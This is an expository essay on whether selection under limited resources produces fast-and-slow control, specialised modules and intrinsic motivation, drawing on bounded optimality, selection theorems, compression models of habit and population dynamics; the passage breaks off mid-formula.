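# Whether dual-process control, specialised modules and intrinsic motivation emerge under resource-constrained selection

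## Scarcity, selection and what it means for a feature to emerge

Every agent, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, has limited time, energy and machinery. Some biologists, psychologists and AI researchers argue that selection under such limits tends to produce the same three features: a fast and a slow mode of control, specialised internal parts, and a taste for exploration or play that brings no immediate benefit. The argument owes much to the economist Herbert Simon, who objected that real decision-makers have far less time and ability to deliberate than economic theory assumed. Trained neural networks offer a new way to test the argument, because an experimenter can set a network's limits and see whether these features appear.

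All three features are familiar from ordinary life. A driver takes the usual road home while thinking about dinner, then meets a closed street and has to work out another route. Dual-process control is this division between habit, which takes little effort, and deliberation, which takes more. People can walk and talk at the same time largely because different circuits handle each task, which is functional specialisation. (Structural modularity is a separate property, in which the wiring forms dense clusters with few links between them.) A well-fed kitten will chase a piece of string even though it gets no food or other external reward for doing so. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation.

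### Selection, policies and the best program for a given machine

Selection here means any process that keeps the variants that score better on some measure. In biological evolution, the measure is fitness. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, lists three requirements for this process: individuals must differ, offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect fitness. Evolutionary algorithms apply the same process to programs. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) in small steps that improve the score. It has no population of competing variants, but it still counts as selection in this broad sense because it retains what scores better.

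An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more. A resource constraint either limits how much of something the agent can use or penalises its use, and the two have different effects.

What would it mean to do as well as possible under a constraint? A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, but working out that action takes time, and no real machine can do it instantly. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate the trouble with tournament chess. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move and lose on the clock. They therefore compare whole programs instead of single actions. If L is the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V is the average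 payoff of running program l on M across the environments E that the agent may face, then the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L.

Because M appears in the formula, the best program for a small, slow machine may be very different from the best program for a large one. Psychologists call much the same idea resource rationality.

The definition has known weaknesses. An agent that decides how long to think must also decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues point out that some inflexible core has to stop this regress, so real agents can only approximate bounded optimality. The computer scientist Sanmay Das adds that the best program depends on which problems the designer expects, and that finding it is usually intractable even when the designer knows the problems. Selection partly solves the regress, since evolution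 or training can set the inflexible core before the agent has to choose, but the core may not be the best one.

### The general argument, premise by premise

The arguments for all three features share a skeleton:

1. The agent's resources are limited. For any particular resource, an experimenter can refute this by supplying more of it and finding that neither the agent's behaviour nor its score changes.
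2. The feature saves resources, or raises performance per unit of resource. Remove it from an otherwise similar agent on the same budget: if the score holds up, the premise is false.
3. Selection can reach designs that have the feature. A hand-built design that outscores everything selection produces, run after run, would count heavily against this.
4. No cheaper alternative does as well. A single rival design with the same score at a lower cost is enough to refute it.
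5. So selected agents tend to have the feature. If agents selected under the stated conditions mostly lack it, at least one premise has failed.

Whether the feature is worth having (premise 2) depends on the kind of scarcity as well as the amount, as Russell and Subramanian proved for a simple case. Their agent has a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time and an average quality. It can run several in turn, and when time is up it uses the best answer so far. If the agent knows the deadline in advance, the optimal program runs only the procedure with the highest average quality among those that finish in time. If each second instead lowers the agent's score by a fixed amount c, the optimal program is still a single procedure, the one with the highest quality minus c times its running time. Running a quick, rough procedure and then a slower, better one can beat a single procedure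 only when the agent does not know when the deadline will fall.

Even then, there may be no gain. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, while the deadline may fall at any moment within ten seconds. Running all three in order is worth 0.25 on average, the same as running the middle one alone, which finishes in time on half of all occasions. They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, with letters coming at irregular intervals. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal series beat the best single procedure by only about 7%, and its lead widened as arrivals became less regular. In this model, having both a fast and a slow mode can help only when the time available is uncertain, not merely limited.

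Reachability (premise 3) needs its own argument, because a design can be optimal without ever appearing. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the theory of agents, argues that if every small change to a high-scoring design scores badly, neither natural selection nor gradient descent has a path to it. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he therefore expects selection to find optima that are broad, meaning that small changes to the design hardly affect its score, and robust, meaning that small changes in the environment hardly affect its score.

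Biology offers an example of an alternative that uses fewer resources (premise 4). Animals that stay fixed in one place do not usually evolve brains, and *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) suggests turning this observation into a theorem. Energy is scarce for sea anemones too, but they save it by living in a way that requires very few decisions.

An argument of this form may seem able to explain anything, since a theorist who finds no modularity can always conclude that modularity would have used too much of the scarce resource. Bhui and colleagues report the same complaint about optimality explanations in general, that any behaviour can be called optimal when the constraints are unclear. Theorists can avoid this problem by stating the resource, the penalty for using it and the rival designs before looking at the result. Relatively few of the arguments for the three features do this in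 full.

### Four grades of emergence

In the strict sense, a feature emerges when it appears without being built in or named in the objective. Few experiments fully meet this definition, so it helps to grade them by how much the designers supplied.

1. No special provision. The designers supply a task, a general-purpose learner and perhaps a resource constraint, and the feature appears. A charge on connections, which in some evolutionary simulations was enough to produce modular networks, still belongs here, because the charge makes no mention of clusters.
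2. Division of labour between supplied parts. The designers build the parts, and selection settles which part does what. The mail sorter is an example: its designers provided forty networks with different running times, and the optimisation only picked and ordered them. A mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, is another.
3. Direct reward. The objective pays for the feature itself or for something very close to it, as when programmers give an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.
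4. Copying from human data. A language model trains on text in which people weigh alternatives, correct themselves and profess curiosity, and it can reproduce all of this whether or not anything was scarce in its own training.

A feature tests the whole argument only if it arises without special provision. When selection divides labour between supplied parts, that is evidence that the division is useful, but not that selection would have built the parts. Direct reward shows that an agent can learn the behaviour, which few people doubted. Copying from text is the weakest evidence about scarcity, although the people who wrote the text were themselves products of selection, so a copied habit may be a good solution to their constraints rather than the agent's.

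The grade also depends on which selection process we consider. Suppose evolution gives an animal a brain that finds novelty rewarding, and the animal then learns to seek novelty. The learning process rewards this behaviour directly, but evolution selects only on survival and offspring, with no special provision for novelty-seeking. The optimal reward framework, a theory of which rewards best serve a separate measure of success, formalises this distinction between the two levels. Mixed cases are also common. For example, a language model may copy a habit from human text, and reward may then strengthen it. Researchers can separate the ingredients by removing them one at a time and retraining.

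### What is scarce for a brain and what is scarce for a network

Nearly everything a brain does uses resources, which Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, group into time, energy and physical machinery. Delays add up when one process has to wait for another. Each extra component takes energy to build, maintain and run, and the animal has to carry it. These demands can combine. For example, nerve cells for hearing must fire faster than those for sight or smell, so they need thicker axons (the fibres that carry the signal), which use more energy. Exploration takes time, and sometimes energy, that the animal could have used on a food source it already knows.

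These demands are effective selection pressures because they all draw on the same energy supply. A mutation that saves a little energy without harming behaviour leaves more for growth and reproduction, so natural selection can favour it even if the animal acts no differently.

Training a neural network usually does not work this way. The designers choose the number of parameters beforehand, and training neither penalises using them nor rewards leaving them idle. In the terms of bounded optimality, the parameter count is part of the machine M, not the payoff V. A fixed size can still make capacity scarce, because when there is more to learn than the network can hold, improving on one task may mean getting worse at another. But below that limit, there is no pressure to use fewer parameters. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, comes closest to such a pressure, but it depends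 on the size of the parameters, not the number or length of connections. A standard network also performs the same computation on an easy input as on a hard one of equal length, so it cannot save computation on the easy one.

A language model can vary how much computation it uses by writing out more or less reasoning before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes more computation. Designers decide whether training penalises that use. Let p(n) be the chance of a correct answer after n tokens of reasoning, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of c per token. Training then favours the length that maximises the expected reward, p(n) − cn. If c is zero, another token is worth writing whenever it improves the chance of success at all. If c is above zero, the model should stop once the next token would add less than c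 to that chance, and the stopping point will differ between easy and hard questions. A hard cap on length, like a known deadline, rules out long answers but doesn't reward short ones.

Electricity is scarce for the company that runs the model, but this scarcity doesn't affect the parameters unless someone writes the cost of electricity into the reward. Companies respond to the scarcity by choosing designs that are cheaper to run. Bhui and colleagues count market selection, alongside genetic evolution, among the processes that produce adaptive behaviour, and competition between AI developers can be seen as an outer round of selection in which energy has a price. However, any feature a model gains this way is there because engineers put it there.

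An argument based on the energy a brain uses does not carry over to a trained network just because both have units called neurons. To apply it to the network, one has to identify what the network's own training limits or penalises.

### The attempt to turn the argument into theorems

Wentworth's selection theorems programme, which he set out in 2021, aims to replace such informal reasoning with proofs. *Selection Theorems* defines a selection theorem as one that identifies what kind of agent a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. Wentworth describes that kind of agent by its "type signature", a term borrowed from programming, which covers the agent's main components, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the underlying physical system.

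Several older results are of this kind. *Some existing selection theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) singles out the Kelly criterion, which concerns gamblers who place a long run of independent bets and can stake up to everything they own. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability one. They end up with most of the money, even if none of them set out to maximise a logarithm. The better-known coherence theorems hold that a betting strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy dominates it. They usually assume a money-like resource and an agent with no internal state, and they predict the outcome of selection only if selection can find the dominating strategy, which is the reachability premise again.

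Stronger results have come from other researchers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. Their method is to offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, for example by betting that an action will succeed at most k times in n tries, or more than k times. A competent agent must pick the likelier branch. By varying k and noting where the agent switches, an observer can read off its estimate of the underlying probability P, with an error of at most

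√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle and δ is its allowed shortfall from the best possible success rate. For an even chance and a shortfall of 10%, the error is at most about 0.25 when n is 10, and about 0.07 when n is 100. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model, as the same paper proves.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extended the approach to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random and do well only on average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considered agents that do not know which of several environments they are in. For example, two mazes might share an identical junction, where the way out is left in one and right in the other. An agent whose memory is the same at the junction in both mazes will turn left equally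 often in both, so it must do badly in at least one. An agent that is near-optimal in both must therefore have a different memory at the junction in each.

These proofs of necessity establish an unusually strong version of premise 4, that no alternative does as well, however many resources it uses. They show what such agents must contain if selection produces them, but not that selection will do so. They also place no penalty on resource use. An older result, Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, comes closer because it favours internal models that take up little space. Nayebi's paper also uses "modularity" in a weak sense. It proves that if the tests fall into separate blocks, a capable agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block, but a highly interconnected network with no separate modules could satisfy that condition.

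Wentworth had hoped for a theorem about internal structure. In 2021 he knew of simulations in which modular networks evolve, but of no general result, and he sketched two reasons why broad optima should be modular. The first is that if a module has many internal parameters and only a narrow interface with the rest of the system, many changes inside it will leave the whole system working, so the optimum is broad. This argument is plausible but informal. The second reason is algebraic. Near the top of a hill in a two-parameter landscape, let a and b be the curvatures for each parameter separately and c the interaction between them. The determinant ab − c² shrinks as the interaction grows, and Wentworth concludes that weak interaction makes for a broad peak. But the area of near-optimal settings is proportional to 1/√(ab − c²), so by that measure a stronger interaction makes the peak broader.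 His conclusion might hold under another measure, since the steepest direction does get steeper as c grows, but the sketch does not prove it.

The programme has at most conjectures about fast and slow control. The post *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) suggests that an animal with no time to spare might prepare "fight" and "flee" in parallel circuits and choose between them once it has judged the predator's strength, but it describes its ideas as rough and attaches open questions to each. None of the theorems above concerns intrinsic motivation. Wentworth has since turned to other work. According to *The Plan*, his 2025 progress report, he worked mostly on natural latents, a mathematical theory of abstraction, in 2023 and 2024.

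## Why a limited agent might have two modes of control

An agent has dual-process control when either of two modes can determine what it does in the same kind of situation. One mode is fast and inflexible and uses few resources, while the other is slower and more flexible but uses more. An experimenter can test flexibility by changing the agent's goal, or the consequences of its actions, and seeing whether its behaviour changes at once or only after fresh practice. People who have just moved house, for example, sometimes drive to their old address out of habit, although they know where they live. The definition also requires a gap between the modes, so an agent whose effort rises smoothly with the difficulty of the problem does not have dual-process control. Much of the argument about dual-process theories is about this distinction.

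### Three distinctions that run together

Psychologists reached the idea of two modes of control by three routes. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe these routes separately in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, then try to explain them with one model.

Researchers who study self-control distinguish automatic from controlled action. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in another colour, such as RED in blue, and are asked either to read the word or to name the ink colour. Reading is automatic because long practice has tied the response to the sight of the word. Naming the ink colour takes control because it goes against that practice, and people do it more slowly when the word and the colour don't match.

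Researchers who study learning distinguish habitual from goal-directed choice. In a common test, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal soon presses less because pressing no longer makes a difference. After long training, animals keep pressing for longer, which is the usual sign of habit. Many researchers describe the same contrast in terms of reinforcement learning. A model-based agent uses a model of the environment to predict the consequences of each action, while a model-free agent repeats actions that were rewarded before.

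The third distinction, between System 1 and System 2, comes from the study of judgement. System 1 relies on heuristics, which are quick rules that use little of the available information, while System 2 reasons more thoroughly. Someone choosing a phone might use System 1 and pick the cheapest, which psychologists call one-reason decision making, or use System 2 and weigh price, battery, camera and size.

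A process can fall on the fast side of one contrast and the slow side of another. A shopper may decide, after careful thought, to compare phones on price alone. The rule is a typical System 1 heuristic, but the shopper is applying it deliberately and for a current purpose. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the standard laboratory test for model-based choice does not closely match other measures of habit. In all three literatures, the slow side tends to involve the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the fast side tends to involve circuits further back that run through the dorsolateral striatum. This rough overlap makes a common explanation worth looking for, but evidence of a split in one of the three is not by itself evidence of a split in the others.

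### Why two systems and not one or ninety-three

Different situations call for different amounts of thought. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) define the best method for a situation as the one whose result has the highest expected value after subtracting the expected value of the time and mental resources it uses. They think evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this problem in advance, so they do not assume that people solve it in their heads. Taken literally, though, the definition gives every situation its own best method, and a mind that held all of these methods would need too many resources, partly because it would have to keep choosing among them.

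In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017) ask how many cognitive systems a bounded-optimal agent should have. With perfect metareasoning, the agent would decide exactly how much to think about each problem, but that calculation is itself intractable. The agent can approximate it by choosing among a few ready-made systems that perform different amounts of computation. Dual-process theory, with one fast and one slow system, is the special case of two. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), they ask why there should be two systems "rather than, say, one or 93".

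Their answer is that each extra system lets the agent fit its effort more closely to the problem, but also adds to the time and effort of deciding which system to use. They worked out the best set of systems for an agent making a single choice between two alternatives, and for one planning a series of actions in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the present state and the action. The best number of systems depended on how much the problems varied and how much time and effort it took to choose between systems. When two was the best number, one system was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. The 2021 article adds that, under a plausible range of conditions, an agent does best with a fast system that does no deliberation and a slow one that deliberates.

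So two systems are best only if problems vary and choosing between systems has a real downside. If all problems were alike, one system would be enough, and if choosing had no downside, the agent might as well have a system for every kind of problem. Milli and colleagues maintain that choosing has a downside whatever mechanism does it, even one that involves no reasoning. An agent that learns by trial and error which system to use will take longer to learn when there are more of them, and its mistakes while learning will hurt its performance.

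Experiments on people support this assumption. *Switching between different cognitive strategies induces switch costs* found that changing strategy itself had a cost when people alternated between rotating an object manually and mentally. It also lists costs that grow with the number of strategies, such as keeping track of how well each one works and remembering what each requires. In visual search, *Dual-Routes and the Cost of Determining Least-Costs* reports evidence that the cost of working out which route is less costly affects which route people take.

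### What a second system is worth

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than either of Milli and colleagues' settings. An agent chooses between two answers by drawing noisy samples of evidence and going with the majority. Each sample points to the right answer 90% of the time on easy problems and 60% of the time on hard ones. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, and each sample subtracts 0.01 points.

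With three samples, the chance of a correct majority on an easy problem is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Subtracting 0.03 for the samples leaves a score of 0.942. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other cases, assuming easy and hard problems are equally common.

| | Always 3 samples | Always 11 samples | 3 if easy, 11 if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right, easy | 0.972 | 0.9997 | 0.972 |
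| Chance of being right, hard | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Score after costs, easy | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.942 |
| Score after costs, hard | 0.618 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Average score | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.793 |

Three samples are nearly always enough on easy problems, so eleven are wasteful. On hard problems, the eight extra samples carry a penalty of 0.08 but raise the chance of being right by more than 0.10. An agent with both systems that always picks the appropriate one scores about 0.013 more than an agent that always draws three samples. If the penalty for telling easy problems from hard ones is more than about 0.013 per problem, the second system isn't worth having.

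The benefit of the second system also depends on the mix of problems. It is about 0.0025 when one problem in ten is hard, peaks at about 0.017 when roughly two-thirds are hard, and is zero when all the problems are of one kind.

This comparison overstates the advantage of having two systems, because a single system could draw some number of samples other than three or eleven. An agent that always drew five would score 0.787. Having two systems would beat that score only if choosing between them lowered the score by less than about 0.006.

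A third system would add much less than a second. Suppose there is also a problem of medium difficulty, as common as the other two, on which each sample is right 75% of the time. The best pair of systems now draws three samples on easy problems and nine on all others, and it beats the best single system, which draws seven, by about 0.0065. Adding a third system that draws eleven samples on the hardest problems would improve the score by only about 0.00002, and almost any penalty for choosing between systems would outweigh that gain. An agent like this has some reason to have two systems but almost none to have more.

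Russell and Subramanian found that an agent facing a fixed penalty per second does best with a single procedure. The penalty per sample is also fixed here, but two systems can still outperform one because the agent can identify the kind of problem it has before it commits itself. Having different kinds of problems that the agent can tell apart is therefore a second possible reason for two modes, besides an uncertain deadline. Both results concern the best design and don't show that selection would reach it.

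### Habit as a compressed copy of deliberate behaviour

Moskovitz and colleagues start from a problem in learning: how can experience with old tasks help with new ones? They use the minimum description length principle, which recommends the model M of some data D that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M).

L is a length in bits. The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the number of bits needed to record how the data differ from the model. A very complicated model can fit the noise in past data and then predict badly, so penalising complexity can improve its predictions.

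Their step is to treat the agent's own behaviour as the data. The agent has a control policy π, which chooses its actions, and a default policy π₀, a simpler summary of what π usually does. Training aims to maximise

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)].

E[R] is the agent's expected total reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy. L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to specify the control policy once the default is known, and λ sets how heavily these two terms count against reward. The extra information is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the control policy is certain to turn left where the default gives left a probability of one-half, the divergence is one bit. If the default gives left a probability of only 1%, the divergence is about 6.6 bits, so acting against a stronger habit carries a larger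 penalty.

Both policies run on recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. The networks have the same size, design and inputs, but they are trained differently, according to the methods in an earlier version, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023). The control network learns to earn reward while staying close to the default policy, and the default network learns to copy the control network. Training penalises only the default network for complexity, by adding noise to its connections and rewarding it for tolerating more noise. Noisier connections carry less information, so the network can keep only a simple version of what it copies.

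One test used a grid of four rooms in which a cue showed the agent where its goal was. The goal was in one corner in 90% of episodes and in the opposite corner in 10%. After 30,000 episodes, the whole agent could reach either corner from anywhere. When the researchers removed the control network, leaving only the default network, the agent always went to the more common corner, whatever the cue. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex make a similar error, heading for familiar places when told to go somewhere new. In a related task with many goals, the researchers added a gate that showed which inputs the default network was using, and found that the network had stopped using the goal cue during training.

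The agent showed the same pattern on the Stroop task. It practised reading words more often than naming colours, and its default network came to respond to the word alone, regardless of the ink colour or the instruction. The control network still named the ink colour correctly when asked. But when word and ink disagreed, the default network's influence made the answer less decisive, so the agent needed more steps to reach the threshold for responding, which reproduces the delay seen in people. The agent also preferred blocks of trials with fewer such conflicts, much as people avoid mentally demanding work, because the objective penalises every departure from the default, even though control did not use up any energy.

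The same model reproduces several findings about habit and judgement. The longer the agent trained on a rewarded action, the longer it took to give up that action once the reward no longer depended on it. Removing the default network weakened this effect. When the researchers reduced the penalty for departing from the default in a judgement task, the control network weighed all the evidence while the default network still relied on a single cue. Only the control network's judgement was visible in the agent's choices.

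The designers supplied the two pathways and decided in advance which would be simpler by putting the complexity penalty on one network and the reward signal on the other. Only the division of labour between them emerged, as training determined what the simple policy kept, which inputs it dropped, and when the control network overrode it. This is still informative because earlier models of this type usually had to withhold some inputs from the default policy by hand, whereas here the two networks learned to use different inputs.

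A useful division also needs a penalty on complexity that is neither very low nor very high. According to *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, when the penalty is very low, the default network becomes complicated and nearly always picks the right action, leaving little for the control network to correct. When the penalty is very high, the default network chooses almost at random, and the control network has to do nearly everything.

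The weakest result concerns the two-step task, the best-known test of model-based choice in people. Each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages but sometimes to the other, and either stage may give a reward. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a model-free agent repeats its first choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based agent switches because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage. In Moskovitz and colleagues' model, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default network the model-free one only under "carefully-chosen" settings. Across much of the range they tried, the patterns were mixed, and either could appear in either network. They point out that people and animals also show mixed patterns. This similarity supports the model as an account of behaviour, but the mixed results weaken the claim that compression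 by itself produces two clearly different modes.

The model also saves fewer resources than one might expect. Both networks run at every step, the control network always determines the final action, and the default network is no smaller than the control network. The objective penalises the description length of the agent's behaviour, but not its use of time or energy. Moskovitz and colleagues argue for simplicity because it helps the agent generalise, and they say explicitly that their case does not rest on fixed limits to what a brain can compute. Agents trained with the penalty learned new goals in the same grid faster than otherwise identical agents trained without it. If Moskovitz and colleagues are right, an agent with ample resources could still benefit from a simple default policy, so finding one would not show that the agent's resources had been scarce.

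### Fast guesses that make slow search affordable

Kelly and Barron (2022), in *The best of both worlds*, observe that neural tissue uses a lot of energy and that, in most natural circumstances, either a fast or a slow system alone would usually find the right answer. This complicates any argument that agents have two systems because they save resources, and evolutionary models had struggled to identify what an animal gains from having both. Kelly and Barron propose that two systems together can narrow a problem down, so that the animal uses its most demanding processing where it matters.

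One argument for two modes of control draws on insects and game-playing programs. According to this argument, dual processes made selective attention possible in insects, and attention transformed what they could learn. The programs use tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each position in a game offers 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. If a trained network can quickly pick out the three most promising moves in each position, only 3⁴, or 81, lines remain. The search is still slower than the network's selection of moves, but it is now short enough to be practical. Programs that combine the two in this way exceed human performance at strategy games.

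This gives the fast mode a different role from the one it has in Milli and colleagues' analysis, where the two systems are alternatives and the agent uses resources to choose between them. In guided search, both contribute to the same decision, so the agent doesn't spend resources on that choice, although it will miss a good move that the fast network fails to suggest. The games are good evidence that the combination is useful but poor evidence that it emerges, because engineers wrote the search procedure and decided how the network would guide it. Selective attention in insects arose without an engineer, but it fits the definition of dual-process control much more loosely, since an animal can attend selectively without any slow, deliberative mode.

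### Whether the two modes are really two

Many psychologists doubt that human thinking divides in this way. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend the division but quote several of these critics. One of them, Magda Osman, wrote in 2004 that the supporting evidence "is consistent with single-system accounts". Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul complained in 2009 of unclear concepts, questionable methods and insufficient evidence.

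Part of the trouble is that theorists have attached so many properties to each type of process. According to the usual list, set out in Sorensen's *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (2016), Type 1 processes are supposed to be fast, automatic, unconscious, associative, undemanding, evolutionarily old and shared with other animals. Type 2 processes are supposed to be slow, controlled, conscious, rule-based, demanding, evolutionarily recent and found only in humans. If these are two natural kinds, the properties in each list should generally occur together. They do not, which the philosopher Richard Samuels calls the crossover problem. For example, judging which of two Arabic numerals is larger takes about 200 milliseconds and appears to be automatic, but numerals are a recent invention. Sorensen adds that implicit racial attitudes seem to be both unconscious and rule-based, and that some of the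 correlations that do hold are trivial, since an automatic process is more or less bound to be fast.

Evans and Stanovich reply by shortening the list of defining features and treating the rest as typical correlates, as *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains. Evans has usually defined Type 2 thinking by its need for working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) and by hypothetical thinking, while Stanovich emphasises cognitive decoupling. Consciousness, speed and the other correlates can then vary without refuting the theory. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less ambitious and doesn't explain what holds each cluster of features together, which Bellini-Leite (2022), in *Dual Process Theory*, calls the unity problem. He suggests that Type 1 processes all rely on prediction grounded in the body, while Type 2 processes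 manipulate symbols.

The argument from limited resources depends only on whether processes that use fewer resources tend to be less flexible. Most of the disputed properties, such as whether a process is conscious or ancient, are irrelevant to it. Selection gives some reason to expect this tendency. An inflexible process that used many resources would lose to almost any rival, while a fully flexible one that used few would displace everything else. Selection should therefore leave a range of compromises in which more flexible processes use more resources. The numerals example doesn't contradict this prediction. But the processes in that range need not fall into two widely separated groups.

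Critics who see control as a continuum make this point. The Unimodel of Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, which Sorensen favours as the simpler theory, places processes along a scale and allows for intermediate and hybrid cases. A thesis, *How Many Minds Do We Need?*, argues that a single reasoning system can explain what two are meant to explain. Moskovitz and colleagues concede that action selection lies on a spectrum from controlled to automatic, and one of the experiments they reproduce shows people moving along it. Volunteers learned arbitrary colour names for various shapes. At first, the colours they saw interfered with naming the shapes more than the shapes interfered with naming the colours. Extensive practice reversed this, as naming the shapes gradually changed from the controlled task to the automatic one.

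Differences between people also look gradual. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* compared people who scored high and low on a test of their tendency to check an appealing first answer. On problems that involved weighing uncertain evidence, the two groups seemed to use the same process, and the better performers seemed to use it more efficiently. The analysis was exploratory and the study correlational, so a refined two-process model might fit the results equally well.

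De Neys makes a related criticism in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*. He finds no solid ground for assuming that some answers are available only to slow thought. If intuition can often produce the same answer, there are fewer problems on which deliberation justifies the extra resources it uses. He also insists that any two-process theory must explain what switches deliberation on. Milli and colleagues attach a penalty to that switch. Moskovitz and colleagues' model needs no such switch, but only because it runs both networks all the time.

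A single adjustable process can outperform two systems. Suppose the invented agent, with its easy and hard problems, draws samples one at a time until one answer leads the other by three. It will draw about 3.7 samples on an average easy problem and 8.1 on a hard one, because weak evidence takes longer to build up a lead. Its average score is 0.826, compared with 0.793 for the agent with two systems, even when there was no penalty for choosing between them. The single rule does better because it adjusts the number of samples to the evidence as it arrives, so the agent doesn't need to know beforehand which problems are hard. Lieder and Griffiths describe a rule of this kind, the drift-diffusion model, which is a standard account of simple decisions in which evidence adds up until it crosses a threshold. They report a proof that this procedure achieves the best possible accuracy for a given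 speed.

Two separate modes make more sense when an agent cannot increase its effort gradually. The agent might have to commit itself before it sees any evidence, as in the table. Or starting to deliberate might itself take effort, perhaps because the agent has to interrupt what it is doing or call up a model of the situation. A very small amount of deliberation would then never be worth starting, so the agent should either act at once or think for some time. Whether brains need this extra effort to start deliberating is an empirical question. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* models mental effort as the recruitment of more or fewer neurons, which is a matter of degree and could even govern how many steps ahead an animal plans, but it concludes that a complete account will also need switching between strategies. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and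 the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) takes the two modes as given and studies when each is worth using, as do the population models in which automatic and controlled agents compete.

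## Whether evolution keeps deliberation once it appears

Milli and colleagues worked out how many systems would suit a single agent facing a given mix of problems. In a population the mix changes, because agents compete for the same food and alter their shared surroundings. Deliberation may help the first few agents that have it and then lose its value as it spreads.

Theorists who say that deliberation "emerges" in a population may mean any of three outcomes. The population may contain two types of agent, one that deliberates and one that does not. Each agent may have both modes and switch between them depending on the situation. Or deliberation may spread, decline and spread again over many generations. A population with two types of agent does not have dual-process control in the usual sense, because no single agent has both modes.

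### Deliberation in an unchanging environment

*Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing* (Rand, Tomlin and colleagues, 2017) starts with a population of two types of agent. Controlled agents always deliberate. Their decisions are worth 1, but deliberating takes time and effort, which reduces their fitness by c to 1 − c. Automatic agents avoid this reduction, but their fixed responses suit the situation less well, so their fitness is 1 − p. The shortfall p is large in a harsh or changeable environment.

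Let x be the share of controlled agents. Under the replicator equation, a standard model of selection, a type's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the type's fitness and the population's average. The average here is x(1 − c) + (1 − x)(1 − p). Subtracting it from 1 − c leaves (1 − x)(p − c), so the share of controlled agents grows at the rate

x(1 − x)(p − c).

While both types are present, the sign of p − c alone determines which one spreads. Suppose c is 0.5 and p is 0.6, so that controlled agents have a fitness of 0.5 and automatic agents 0.4. If controlled agents start at 1% of the population, they will make up half of it after about 46 units of time and 99% after about 92. With p at 0.4, they would decline just as fast. The two types can coexist only if p and c are exactly equal, so in an unchanging environment selection almost always removes one of them.

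### How deliberation can undermine itself

Rand and colleagues then let the population change both its environment and the cost of control. Controlled agents make the environment richer and more stable, for example by inventing better ways to grow food, and this makes fixed responses work better. The shortfall p therefore moves towards 1 − x at the rate ((1 − x) − p)/τ, where τ is the lag. Automatic agents raise the cost of control to c + w(1 − x) by snatching food or using up what others were saving, where w is the strength of this interference. In the basic model the cost adjusts at once, because competition acts faster than technology.

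One of their examples has c = 0.5, w = 0.15 and a lag of 50, and begins with 1% of agents controlled and p at 0.9. Control lowers an agent's fitness by about 0.65 when nearly everyone is automatic and by 0.50 when nearly everyone is controlled. At first p is well above 0.65, so controlled agents multiply. As automatic agents become scarcer, this penalty shrinks and control spreads even faster. The environment improves too, but so slowly that controlled agents have nearly taken over by the time p drops below 0.50. Automatic agents then do better, because they benefit from the improved environment without the penalty for deliberating. As they multiply, the penalty grows again and the environment starts to deteriorate. Control can't recover until p has climbed to nearly 0.65, and by then average fitness has fallen sharply. The cycle then repeats.

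With a short lag, the same population would settle at about 41% controlled agents. Cycles begin when the lag exceeds

(1 − w)² / [cw(1 − c − w)],

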